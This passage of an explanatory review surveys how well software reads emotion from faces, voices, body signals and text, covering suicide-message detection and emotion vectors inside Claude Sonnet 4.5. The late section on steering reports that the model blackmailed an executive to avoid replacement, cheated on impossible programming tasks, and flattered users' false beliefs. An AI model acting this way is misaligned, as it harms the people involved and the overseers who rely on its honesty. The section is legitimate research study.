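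Psychologists test this skill with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at photographs of the area around the eyes and choose the word that best describes each person's mental state. It has featured in more than 800 studies, according to *Reading the Eyes in VR* (2026), partly because it is quick and simple to give. People with autism often score lower on it. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave language models a similar picture test, SEE-48, along with written tests of empathy. It reports that large models consistently outperformed people in cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else thinks or feels. That conclusion combines results from pictures and text, so it doesn't isolate how well the models read eyes.

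Even a perfect score on an eyes test would be limited evidence that a model can read emotion. Barrett and colleagues note that the original test uses photographs of posed faces, so a model that gets every item right has learned only which word people attach to a certain look. Treatment programmes for autistic people often teach them to recognise the same kind of standard expression, but the reviewers found that this training does little for their skills in everyday life.

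### Differences by culture, race, age and sex

The third row of the table above shows the clearest measured difference between groups. A model trained on Americans scored 0.01 when predicting Japanese participants' feelings from their faces, no better than chance, while a model trained in Japan scored 0.80. Most of the failure came from differences in how intense people's expressions were. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were more than 60% stronger in North America and Europe than in Japan. When the researchers rescaled the expressions to each country's average and spread, the American model's score rose to 0.67. The Japanese figures come from only 61 participants, who watched about 274 videos each, so a larger sample could change the exact numbers.

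This supports Keltner's side of the theoretical dispute, since the expressions seem to mean much the same in both countries. It also shows that a product can fail almost completely on a new population even when the expressions are shared. The correction is simple in principle, but it requires data from the new population and a decision about which population each person belongs to. Some people may fit neither scale, such as a Japanese employee who has spent 20 years in Chicago.

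Developers have done most of the available checks on whether these systems work equally well across race and other demographic groups. Cowen and Prasad report that their network performed consistently across all the demographic groups in an existing set of images, but they checked only the 16 expressions that it recognised best, and the result can't be generalised to other companies' products. Such a test can also miss bias that the network shares with human raters, because it compares the network's answers with their labels. If raters tend to see anger in the neutral faces of one group, a network that copies them will score equally well on every group. To find that kind of bias, researchers would need the people in the pictures to say how they felt.

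Age and sex could also affect how closely facial expressions match feelings. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* describes many studies in which older and younger adults' facial expressions did not differ, along with some in which older adults' expressions were weaker and others in which they were stronger. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* treats sex as another source of variation. If the link between expression and feeling is weaker in one group, software will make more mistakes about that group even if it measures every facial movement perfectly, and more varied training pictures won't fix that.

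Some people are at a disadvantage because of the shape of their faces. Barrett and colleagues cite research in which observers judged people less trustworthy when their facial structure resembled a scowl, and in which defendants who looked untrustworthy received harsher sentences. Software that compares everyone with the same template could repeat that error every time it analyzes such a face. Software could instead compare each person with their own usual expression, but it would first have to observe them long enough to learn it.

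## Reading emotion from voices and body signals

People say "I'm fine" to reassure a friend, to show irritation or while in distress, and the transcript is the same each time. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the voice company Hume AI, uses this example to explain what a transcript loses. Listeners tell these cases apart partly by pitch, loudness, tempo and voice quality. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and loudness mostly on how hard the speaker pushes air through them. Tempo covers speaking rate and pauses. Voice quality is how breathy, creaky or strained the voice sounds. Engineers measure part of it as jitter and shimmer, small irregularities in timing and strength from one vibration to the next.

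Early systems computed such measurements for each clip and passed them to a classifier. Experts chose the measurements, and *Speech Emotion* (2022) notes that the lists were often very long. Most newer systems start from a network that has learned its own features from unlabelled speech. During this pre-training, developers hide short stretches of each recording and the network learns to predict what is missing. They then train it further on a much smaller amount of emotional speech labelled for emotion. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, used a version of WavLM pre-trained on more than 94,000 hours of speech and had 104 hours of labelled English data.

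Users can ask a speech language model how a speaker feels. An encoder turns the sound into numbers that a language model can process alongside text. An assistant that transcribes speech first and passes on only the text loses the speaker's tone.

### Acted and natural speech

Most speech-emotion datasets use acted speech. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) brings together 35 datasets from 15 languages, of which 28 are acted and seven come from podcasts, television and other everyday sources. The researchers trained Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model, on each dataset and tested it on held-out clips from the same dataset. Its macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged 66.0 on acted speech and 40.1 on natural speech. It scored 99.9 on EmoV-DB, in which four actors read scripted lines, but below 40 on MSP-Podcast, even though that corpus has more than 200,000 clips.

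The two averages measure slightly different things, because labels for acted speech usually come from the actor's instructions and labels for natural speech come from listeners. Some acted datasets also have only one or two speakers, so the same voices appear in training and testing. A near-perfect score on such a dataset may be weak evidence that a system can read emotion in a stranger's voice.

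*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, a competition in which 93 teams worked with podcast speech and could not train on the test speakers. One task was to assign clips to eight emotion categories, with 400 test clips for each. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which combined 14 separate models and reached a macro-F1 of 0.432 and an accuracy of 43.2%. Random guessing would be 12.5% accurate.

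High accuracy is easier to reach on ordinary speech than on this test because far more ordinary speech is neutral (the training data had 29,243 neutral clips and 1,120 fearful ones). But ordinary speech also includes clips whose emotion is ambiguous, which makes it harder. The organisers left out of the test any clip on which the annotators had not agreed, and such clips made up about 19% of the training data. The winning team found the disagreements useful for training, as F1 fell by about 8% on average when they used only the label with the most votes for each clip instead of the full spread of votes.

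### Arousal, valence and the words

An emotionally aroused speaker tends to breathe harder and tense the muscles around the larynx, which makes the voice louder and higher. Delight and rage both have this effect, so it is easier to tell from a voice whether someone is worked up than whether they are pleased.

El-Tawil and colleagues trained one model on the sound of podcast speech and another on its transcripts, then compared both models' predictions with observers' ratings in three English corpora. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC).

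| Test corpus | Arousal from sound | Arousal from text | Valence from sound | Valence from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| IEMOCAP (acted dialogue) | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| MuSE (unscripted monologues) | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Sound predicts arousal much better than text in every row. Text predicts valence much better than sound on the monologues and slightly worse elsewhere. The valence comparison overstates how well sound does on its own, because a network pre-trained on thousands of hours of speech also picks up words.

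Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, measured how much a speech model relied on the speaker's words. They transcribed the podcast clips automatically and had a synthetic voice read the transcripts with no emotional intonation. The model's CCC for arousal fell from 0.745 to 0.041, but its CCC for valence fell only from 0.634 to 0.386, about 60% of the original score. Roughly a third of the words in the transcripts were wrong, so the words may contribute more than this result shows. The model had learned to use the words during its emotion training, since a version whose pre-trained layers the researchers left unchanged scored only 0.015 for valence on the synthetic speech.

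The model handled negation poorly. Adding a negation to a neutral sentence lowered the predicted valence, but negating a negative sentence did not raise it. The model would therefore probably not rate "that wasn't a dreadful flight" as more positive than "that was a dreadful flight". In the training data, clips with more negations had slightly lower valence ratings, and the researchers suspect that the model learned to use this pattern as a shortcut.

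Combining sound with a transcript is now standard. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025) won the challenge's other task, predicting ratings, with a pair of models, one of which also used text (*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*). Their system scored 0.683 for arousal, 0.642 for valence and 0.498 for dominance (how much in control the speaker sounds). The organisers' baseline scored slightly lower, at 0.639, 0.623 and 0.478. On the team's own validation data, adding text to a speech model raised the valence score by 0.033 and the arousal score by 0.016.

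A good valence score may therefore come largely from what people say. Such software can still sort angry complaints from friendly ones, but it may miss callers whose voices contradict their words, which is a problem for anyone who buys it to find them.

### When tone and words conflict

Speech language models have the same weakness in a stronger form. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested them on neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken in emotional voices. Most of the models were right 25% to 35% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, every model did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on recordings paired with text that contradicted the voice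 about emotion, sarcasm or the speaker's identity. On average, the models' answers followed the text 78% of the time.

Newer models still miss mild emotion. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) generated 353 spoken tasks in neutral and frustrated synthetic voices. They told eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, to judge only the tone. When the wording was neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices as frustrated. Seven of the eight detected actors' strong anger in 73% to 100% of clips, so a test on acted anger would have misled a buyer about how well they detect milder emotion.

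The synthetic frustration was faint, and people also had trouble recognising it. Ten listeners labelled 56% of the frustrated excerpts and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated, which made them right 65.3% of the time. If 5% of callers were frustrated and a listener labelled them at those rates, only about one in ten of the callers labelled frustrated would actually be frustrated.

The information does seem to reach the models. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two of them, and it picked the frustrated version from a pair 67% and 69% of the time. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, could read the correct tone from the late layers in eight of 11 combinations of model and task, but the final answers often didn't reflect it. More training on tone may therefore fix much of the problem. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026)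 describes a model that outperformed competing models on four tests of information beyond the words after about 1,000 hours of audio training, but did much worse without training specific to these tasks.

### New languages and new recordings

The table of El-Tawil and colleagues' results also shows that a system can perform worse on a corpus it wasn't trained on. The podcast-trained speech model's scores fell from 0.65 to 0.48 for arousal and from 0.60 to 0.42 for valence when it was tested on the monologues, even though all three corpora are in English and use the same general kind of observer ratings.

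Halmai and Gosztolya trained a model on English podcasts and tested it on a Taiwanese Mandarin corpus that used the same annotation protocol. On most measures, it scored 0.05 to 0.1 below a model trained on 102 hours of Mandarin. Two hours of Mandarin were enough to close the gap for arousal, but valence needed about 20. This is encouraging for languages with little data, although moving a product to a new language usually also involves new microphones and different annotation rules.

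The Mandarin model was also easy to match on valence, because its own CCC was only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for arousal. The researchers suspect that its valence score was low because WavLM was pre-trained mostly on English. People seem to cope better with unfamiliar languages. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) cites a 2013 comparison in which a change of language reduced human listeners' performance less than that of the classifiers of the time.

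In some settings, people disagree too much about which emotions they hear for their labels to be a reliable test of software. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) used recordings of 65 patients and relatives. Annotators agreed well on happiness, with a kappa of 0.76, but barely at all on fear (0.08) or surprise (0.01). Kappa passed 0.2, a lenient threshold, for only 39 of the 65 recordings. An accuracy figure for fear would mean little on these recordings, because the annotators did not agree on which speakers sounded afraid.

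### Heart, skin, brain and keyboard

Body signals seem to offer a way round this, since people can't easily fake a pulse. Most of these signals come from the autonomic nervous system, which runs the body's automatic functions. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for effort or threat, and its parasympathetic branch dominates at rest.

A skin-conductance sensor passes a tiny current across the skin, which conducts better when sweat glands are active. The sympathetic nervous system controls those glands, so the reading follows arousal. In *Autonomic arousal to emojis* (Patel, Dixit and Bhagat, 2025), 100 people responded to emojis paired with emotional words. Their skin conductance was higher than in a neutral condition whether the emoji matched or contradicted the word.

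Heart rate is harder to interpret because both branches affect it. A faster pulse can mean more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity or both. *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* warns that researchers can't infer one branch's activity from the other's. Researchers mainly use heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, to track the parasympathetic branch.

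Researchers have long disagreed about whether any combination of these readings identifies a particular emotion. William James thought that each emotion had its own bodily pattern, and *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate* supports his view. It attributes the mixed results of early studies to unreliable recordings and to researchers not checking that participants felt the intended emotion. But *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* cites a later meta-analysis that failed to confirm distinct patterns. *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults* cites another in which positive emotions produced weak, variable responses or none, and could not be told apart. There is somewhat better evidence for valence. According to *Reliability of Physiological Responses Induced by Basic Emotions*, bodily responses differ more consistently between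 negative and positive emotions than between specific ones. Even if James was right, a wristband maker would have the same problem as the early studies, because it can't check what its customers feel.

Systems that read brain signals usually use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp measure small voltage changes from large groups of nerve cells firing together. Blinks and clenched jaws also produce voltages, often larger ones. A system that appears to detect happiness in the brain may partly be detecting the muscles of a smile, and a camera could detect the smile at lower cost.

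Typing rhythm is the least direct of these signals. Software records how long a person holds each key and pauses between keys. Someone may type slowly because they are sad, tired, composing a difficult sentence or eating.

Laboratories remove most of these other causes. Participants sit still, and the researcher knows when the frightening film started. Outside the laboratory, people stand up throughout the day, which can raise their heart rate. In *Autonomic Nervous System Activity in Young Subjects Exposed to Orthostatic Posture*, a pilot study of healthy young adults, average heart rate rose when people stood up but not when they looked at emotional pictures.

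If a wristband detected raised arousal perfectly, and its wearer had 20 minutes of it a day from stress and 100 from stairs, brisk walking and coffee, only one flagged minute in six would reflect stress. Adding a motion sensor could rule out the stairs and walking, but the wristband would then miss stress that occurs while the wearer is moving, and it would still flag arousal from coffee.

### Combining signals

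Combining several signals might offset the weaknesses of each. A system can run a separate model on each signal and merge the answers at the end. It can also merge the internal features earlier, so that the network can learn, for example, that a cheerful word means something else in a flat voice. In *MEDUSA*, merging early and repeatedly worked better than merging only at the end, which lowered F1 by about 6%.

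Bayes' rule gives a sense of the possible gain. Using the earlier notation, with base rate $b$, reliability $r$ and specificity $s$, the odds that a person is angry when two independent signals both raise a flag are:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{r_1}{1-s_1} \times \frac{r_2}{1-s_2}$$

In the earlier example of a company monitoring its workers, 13.6% of the flags from one signal are correct. When a second, equally good signal agrees, 32% are correct, but only 9% of the angry workers trigger both signals.

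The formula assumes that errors in the signals are independent, but often they aren't. A worker who has just run up the stairs has a fast pulse, damp skin and a strained voice, so three sensors can all be wrong for the same reason. Extra signals also don't help with every task. In the baseline tests for *MER 2026* (2026), an emotion-recognition challenge, combining sound, text and video improved predictions of a person's own emotion but not of their conversation partner's.

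A system trained with observers' votes as labels learns to predict those votes, even if it combines data from a camera, a microphone and a wristband. A pulse may contain information that no observer could see, but this training favours using it only if it helps to predict the votes.

Training on people's own emotion reports can help a model predict how others rate themselves, but the benefit depends on whose reports are used. El-Tawil and colleagues further trained their podcast-trained models on the IEMOCAP actors' self-ratings. A text model's agreement with the MuSE speakers' own ratings of valence (how positive or negative they felt) rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34, while the speech model's fell from 0.26 to 0.04. The researchers think the speech model had adapted to the way actors sound.

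## Reading emotion from written text

Written text conveys only what the writer chose to put down, without facial expression or tone of voice. It is the easiest signal to collect because it needs no camera or sensor. The European Union's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools does not cover it. Developers first relied on word lists, then on classifiers trained on labelled text, and now often on language models that follow a written instruction. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that is hard for all three methods: "I love morning classes." The writer may enjoy the classes or may be complaining about them sarcastically.

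### From word lists to language models

A word list gives each word a score, for instance for valence, and a program averages the scores of the listed words in a message:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(w_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in the message that are on the list and $v(w_i)$ is the score of word $i$. If "love" has a score of 0.9, "morning" 0.2 and "classes" 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, the message scores 0.37, which is mildly positive. "I don't love morning classes" would get the same score unless the list or the program accounted for "don't".

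A trained classifier can learn how "don't" changes the meaning of the words after it. Developers usually start with a network such as RoBERTa, pre-trained on ordinary text, and train it further on thousands of labelled messages. The resulting classifier would probably label the sarcastic example as joy or love, because most people who write "I love" mean it and most annotators take it at face value. If the annotators mislabelled similar sarcastic messages, the classifier has learned to make the same mistake.

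With a language model, the user describes the task in ordinary words and may add a few examples. The model can list both readings of the sentence and can choose between them using an earlier message in which the writer complained about a 5 a.m. alarm. Without such a message, it cannot determine which reading is right, but it will still give a single label if the instruction requires one.

The older methods are still useful when combined with newer ones. Tee (2026), in *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, added word-list scores to a RoBERTa classifier and clearly beat a simpler baseline at predicting how writers had rated their own mood.

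### Scores by language

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that covered 32 languages and more than 100,000 short texts. Fluent speakers marked each text for anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise. The organisers defined the target as "the emotion most people believe the speaker might have felt", so the scores measure agreement with readers. In one part, teams could train on labelled texts in the test language, and in another they could use only labelled texts in other languages.

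| Language | Labelled training texts | Best macro-F1 with them | Best macro-F1 without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2,556 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| Russian | 2,679 | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| English | 2,768 | 0.823 | 0.797 |
| Hausa | 2,145 | 0.751 | 0.709 |
| Chinese | 2,642 | 0.709 | 0.689 |
| Yoruba | 2,992 | 0.461 | 0.360 |
| Swahili | 3,307 | 0.386 | 0.381 |
| Emakhuwa (Mozambique) | 1,551 | 0.325 | 0.210 |

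Swahili scored low even though it had more labelled examples than English, and those examples barely improved its score. A possible reason is that language models' general training probably included far less Swahili than English, though the Swahili labels may also be noisier.

Scores also depend on the kind of text. Annotators made up the Hindi sentences after the organisers asked for emotional sentences on a given topic, so the emotion in them was posed. A company that wants to analyse Hindi complaints should therefore not expect a score of 0.926. Some of the Yoruba and Emakhuwa texts came from the news, where writers show less emotion.

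The team that did best in 20 of the 28 languages in the main contest combined several language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models may do better. Muhammad and colleagues warn that systems built on their data may be unreliable for individual texts. They forbid commercial use and high-risk government use without the dataset creators' approval.

### What writers say about their own emotions

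To compare readers with writers, Li and colleagues asked 123 social media users in the United States to submit their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions each one expressed, or mark it neutral. Six other people and five language models then labelled the same 729 posts. Three of the six people shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the writer in at least two of these.

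| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Readers similar to the writer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers different from the writer | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Precision is the share of a reader's or model's labels that the writer had also chosen, and recall is the share of the writer's labels that the reader or model found. The models beat people because their recall was higher. Their precision was no better than that of similar readers, and on average about six in ten of their labels did not match the writer's. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date.

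People and models recognised emotions well when the writer named the emotion or wrote something like "thank you". They did badly on posts with few clues, such as one introducing a pet dove called Toki, which the writer had marked as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Replies from Reddit were hard to judge without the rest of the conversation. Many writers chose "neutral" for posts that contained recognisable signs of emotion, so emotional wording does not prove that the writer meant to express an emotion.

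That survey asked what each post expressed. A 2026 competition came closer to felt emotion by using essays and lists of feeling words from American service workers, who answered the question "How are you feeling?" and rated their own valence and arousal. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which gave GPT-5 labelled examples and asked it for emotion words that a program then converted into numbers. Models in early trials tended to choose values that were too strong, so the instructions told the model to pick the weakest value the text supported.

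The system's predictions correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. When the system scores a text as more pleasant than average, there is about a 73% chance that the writer feels better than average. The same method of estimation gave about 60% for facial expressions. But these writers were answering a direct question about their feelings, and someone writing to a bank or a manager has less reason to be open. The good result for arousal also came largely from people whose earlier answers the model had seen.

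The text was much less useful for forecasting how a writer's mood would change by the next entry. Hryhoryeva and colleagues got their best forecasts from a small network that used earlier ratings but not the text. It scored 0.675 for valence and 0.683 for arousal. A simple formula that used only the latest rating scored 0.615 and 0.670, and adding the text lowered its scores to 0.430 and 0.405. The formula works partly because the rating scale has limits, so a person who has just chosen the top rating can only stay there or go down.

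### Sarcasm, hidden feelings and culture

*Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 roughly matched people at judging sentiment, emotional intensity and political stance, but had trouble with sarcasm. The paper explains that no single keyword reliably marks sarcasm and that a phrase such as "Yeah, right" can be sincere or dismissive. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but they still need information about the writer or the situation.

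Hidden emotions are harder to study because researchers need to know what the writer was hiding. One approach is to use fictional characters whose emotions are known. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions. They trained a simple classifier to identify the emotion from the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifier was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% of the time when the character talked about a neutral topic, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

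These figures are weak evidence about real people. Each scenario began with a description of the character's emotional state, which probably made the task easier. When the researchers ran the classifier on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion. They suspect it had learned quirks of the invented dialogues.

In Li and colleagues' study, readers who were culturally and socially closer to the writer were slightly better at recognizing the writer's emotions. All the writers lived in the United States, so differences between countries could be larger. Telling the language models the writer's age, gender and race improved their answers only slightly.

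### Gender

A model may also read the same behaviour differently in men and women. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs and a copy of each with the person's gender swapped. The models chose from 26 emotions for every version, and the study checked whether each model used each label equally often for men and women.

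GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA showed no significant difference on any label. GPT-4o mini differed on doubt or confusion, Mistral on pleasure, and LLaMA on anticipation and sensitivity. Herbert and colleagues treat these four differences as evidence of bias, but chance alone would be expected to produce more. They ran 155 tests and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, so about eight tests would be expected to pass even if no model had any bias.

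The study is therefore weak evidence of bias, but it does not rule bias out. It compared totals, so it could miss a model that labelled men as angry more often in offices and women as angry more often in kitchens. An earlier study, *Angry Men, Sad Women*, found gendered stereotypes when it gave models a situation and a gender and asked for an emotion.

Herbert and colleagues also tried to remove the differences from Mistral. Telling it to disregard any gender bias did not clearly help, and when they gave it two matched examples, there were significant differences on five labels. After they trained it on 100 descriptions, each in a male and a female version with the same emotion labels, no significant differences remained.

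A small amount of one-sided training had large effects. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral on 200 descriptions of women and another on 200 descriptions of men, then gave both the same 1,000 descriptions that did not indicate gender. The copy trained on descriptions of women chose "suffering" 79 times and "disquietment" 76 times, while the copy trained on descriptions of men chose "suffering" 20 times and "disquietment" 188 times. The two training sets may have differed by chance in the emotions they contained, but a developer who trains on a small, unbalanced set could introduce the same kind of error without noticing.

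### Detecting suicidal messages

Missing an emotion matters most when the writer is in danger, and some laws now require chatbot operators to detect suicidal messages. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) tested detection on real text from teenagers' phones. They used software to record 171,468 messages, searches and other entries typed by 22 high-risk teenagers. Trained staff found that 749 of these (0.44%) related to suicide.

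GPT-4o mini and a word list that the researchers had adapted to teenagers' language each found 86% of these entries and missed about 105. The word list also produced about 490 false alarms and GPT-4o mini about 1,150, so 57% of the word list's flags were correct, compared with 36% of GPT-4o mini's. Both methods had a specificity above 98%, but these entries were so rare that false alarms still made up a large share of the flags. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and a current one might do better than the word list.

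In a younger group at lower risk, only 34 of 54,221 entries related to suicide, and the word list's F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40.

Most correct flags did not mean that the teenager was suicidal at the time. Staff read all 8,247 entries the word list had flagged in one larger group and found that 53% related to suicide. Of those, an estimated 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, and others expressed concern for a friend or described something in the past. About 14.5% of the suicide-related entries, or roughly one in 13 of all flagged entries, expressed the writer's own current and serious intention or active thoughts of suicide.

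A service can deal with this uncertainty by having someone follow up on a flagged message. Supportiv, a company that runs small group chats for people who are struggling, has a classifier that alerts a human moderator, who then asks the person directly about suicidal intent. This gives the moderator information that was not in the original message. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, studied 169,181 of these chats and found suicidal thoughts in 3.19% of them. The classifier and the moderators agreed 90.3% of the time. That figure may be inflated, because moderators often saw the classifier's alert before they judged the case, and all the authors are current or former employees of the company.

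Chatbots without a moderator depend more on automatic detection. *Beyond Simulations* examined 20,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot that has a separate safety classifier. Clinicians confirmed that the classifier had missed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 sessions. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

The true number of misses is probably higher, because clinicians saw only sessions that another language model had picked out. In the half of the sample from December 2025, that model picked out 224 sessions. The classifier had detected 156 of these, and clinicians confirmed 35 of the others as real cases. If all 156 detections were correct, the classifier found 82% of the real cases among the 224 sessions. If any were wrong, it found a smaller share.

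Detection can also fail because of details unrelated to what the text says about suicide. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes an invented 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, showed its crisis banner in all 16 responses when the description included no medical test results, and in none of 16 when it included normal results. The banner appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts.

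The results of these studies cannot be combined into one accuracy figure for distress detection, because some studies counted any mention of suicide and others counted only signs of the writer's own suicidal thoughts or self-harm. *Between Help and Harm* proposes a shared set of six crisis categories, with 2,046 test messages, which could make future results easier to compare. None of these methods can identify a person in distress who writes nothing about it.

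### Emotion inside a language model

Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion while it processes text. They began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling each one. As the model processes a story, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. The researchers averaged these numbers over all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

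$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171}\bar{a}_j$$

Here $\bar{a}_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$. The researchers call the result, $v_e$, an emotion vector, a direction in the network's activity that goes with that emotion. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. To measure how strongly an emotion is present at any point in a new text, they calculated how far the activity there pointed in the direction of that emotion's vector.

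The vectors respond to more than individual words. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" a positive emotion produce similar activity, much as a simple word list would give them similar scores. In later layers, the activity for "not feeling" the emotion falls almost to zero.

In another test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol. When the researchers changed the dose from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the vector for "terrified" became more active in later layers. The vector was responding to the danger of the situation, though the user had expressed no fear. Even a perfect reading of these vectors would therefore not measure what the writer feels.

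The researchers also examined whether the model represents the user's emotions separately from those of Claude, the character whose replies it writes. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, almost unrelated set for the other party's. Neither set is specific to the user or Claude, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the two with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore separates the two parties' emotions by whose turn it is. The vectors track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no persistent signal for either party's mood.

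The activity of a model's emotion vectors just before it replies reflects the emotion of the reply. This activity correlated at 0.87 with the emotion measured in the reply, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. For instance, when a user is frightened, the vector for "loving" becomes more active as the model is about to reply.

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding or subtracting them while the model ran, a technique called steering. In one scenario, an AI email assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to 0%.

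In programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they strongly increased it. In one case, the vector led the model to cheat without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

Steering also changed how the model treated users. Increasing the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made it more likely to agree with false beliefs, and reducing them made it harsher. When a user claimed to paint future events, the unsteered model politely explained why this was probably coincidence, but with more of the "loving" vector it encouraged the belief. The experiments did not test whether steering affected how accurately the model judged users' feelings.

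Anthropic's researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and write that they do not imply any subjective experience. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) objects that shaping outputs is only a small part of what emotions do in living things. He adds that Claude's consistent, separate representations of emotions fit poorly with evidence that the same human emotion produces varying patterns in the brain. That consistency may come partly from how the researchers found the vectors. They asked the model to write each story about a named emotion, so the vectors capture what it has learned about how people write about desperation or calm. Written accounts may be far more uniform than the feelings themselves.

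## How language models score on tests of emotional understanding

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence in people with written tests. A typical item describes a fictional person's situation in a few sentences and asks what that person probably feels, or what would help. Language models now outscore the average person on several of these tests. It is less clear whether the models understand real people better than humans do, because the characters in the tests are invented and the test makers decide what they feel.

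### Five tests made for people

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025.

Two of the tests ask what a character feels. The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) has 42 short items, most with five emotion words to choose from. GEMOK-Blends has 20 longer stories about people who feel two emotions, and test-takers infer both from clues such as a racing heart or an urge to sing.

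The other three tests are about handling emotions. In the 44 items of the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), test-takers choose the most effective of four actions for someone in an unpleasant situation. The remaining two tests are parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), which is set in the workplace. In the 28 items of GECo Regulation, test-takers choose which two of four thoughts they would have in an upsetting situation. In the 20 items of GECo Management, they choose which of five things they would do when a colleague or client is upset.

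Here is an invented item in the style of the STEU: "Dana has spent two months secretly planning a party for her father. The day before, her brother tells him about it. Dana is most likely to feel (a) pride, (b) anger, (c) relief, (d) regret, (e) boredom."

A test maker can use theory to decide the right answer, as in the STEU. An appraisal theorist would reason that the event spoils something Dana wanted and that another person caused it, which is the pattern for anger. If Dana had let the secret slip herself, the pattern would fit regret. A test maker can also ask experts, as in the STEM, or use consensus scoring, where the right answer is the one that most people choose.

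GEMOK-Blends and the GECo tests also use theory to score answers, and GEMOK-Blends combines it with data on which clues go with which emotion. In GECo Regulation, for instance, test-takers earn points for choosing thoughts that accept a setback or put it in perspective, but not for choosing thoughts that blame oneself or others. Dana is fictional, so none of these methods can check an answer against Dana's own report. A real person in the same situation might have been dreading the party and feel relieved.

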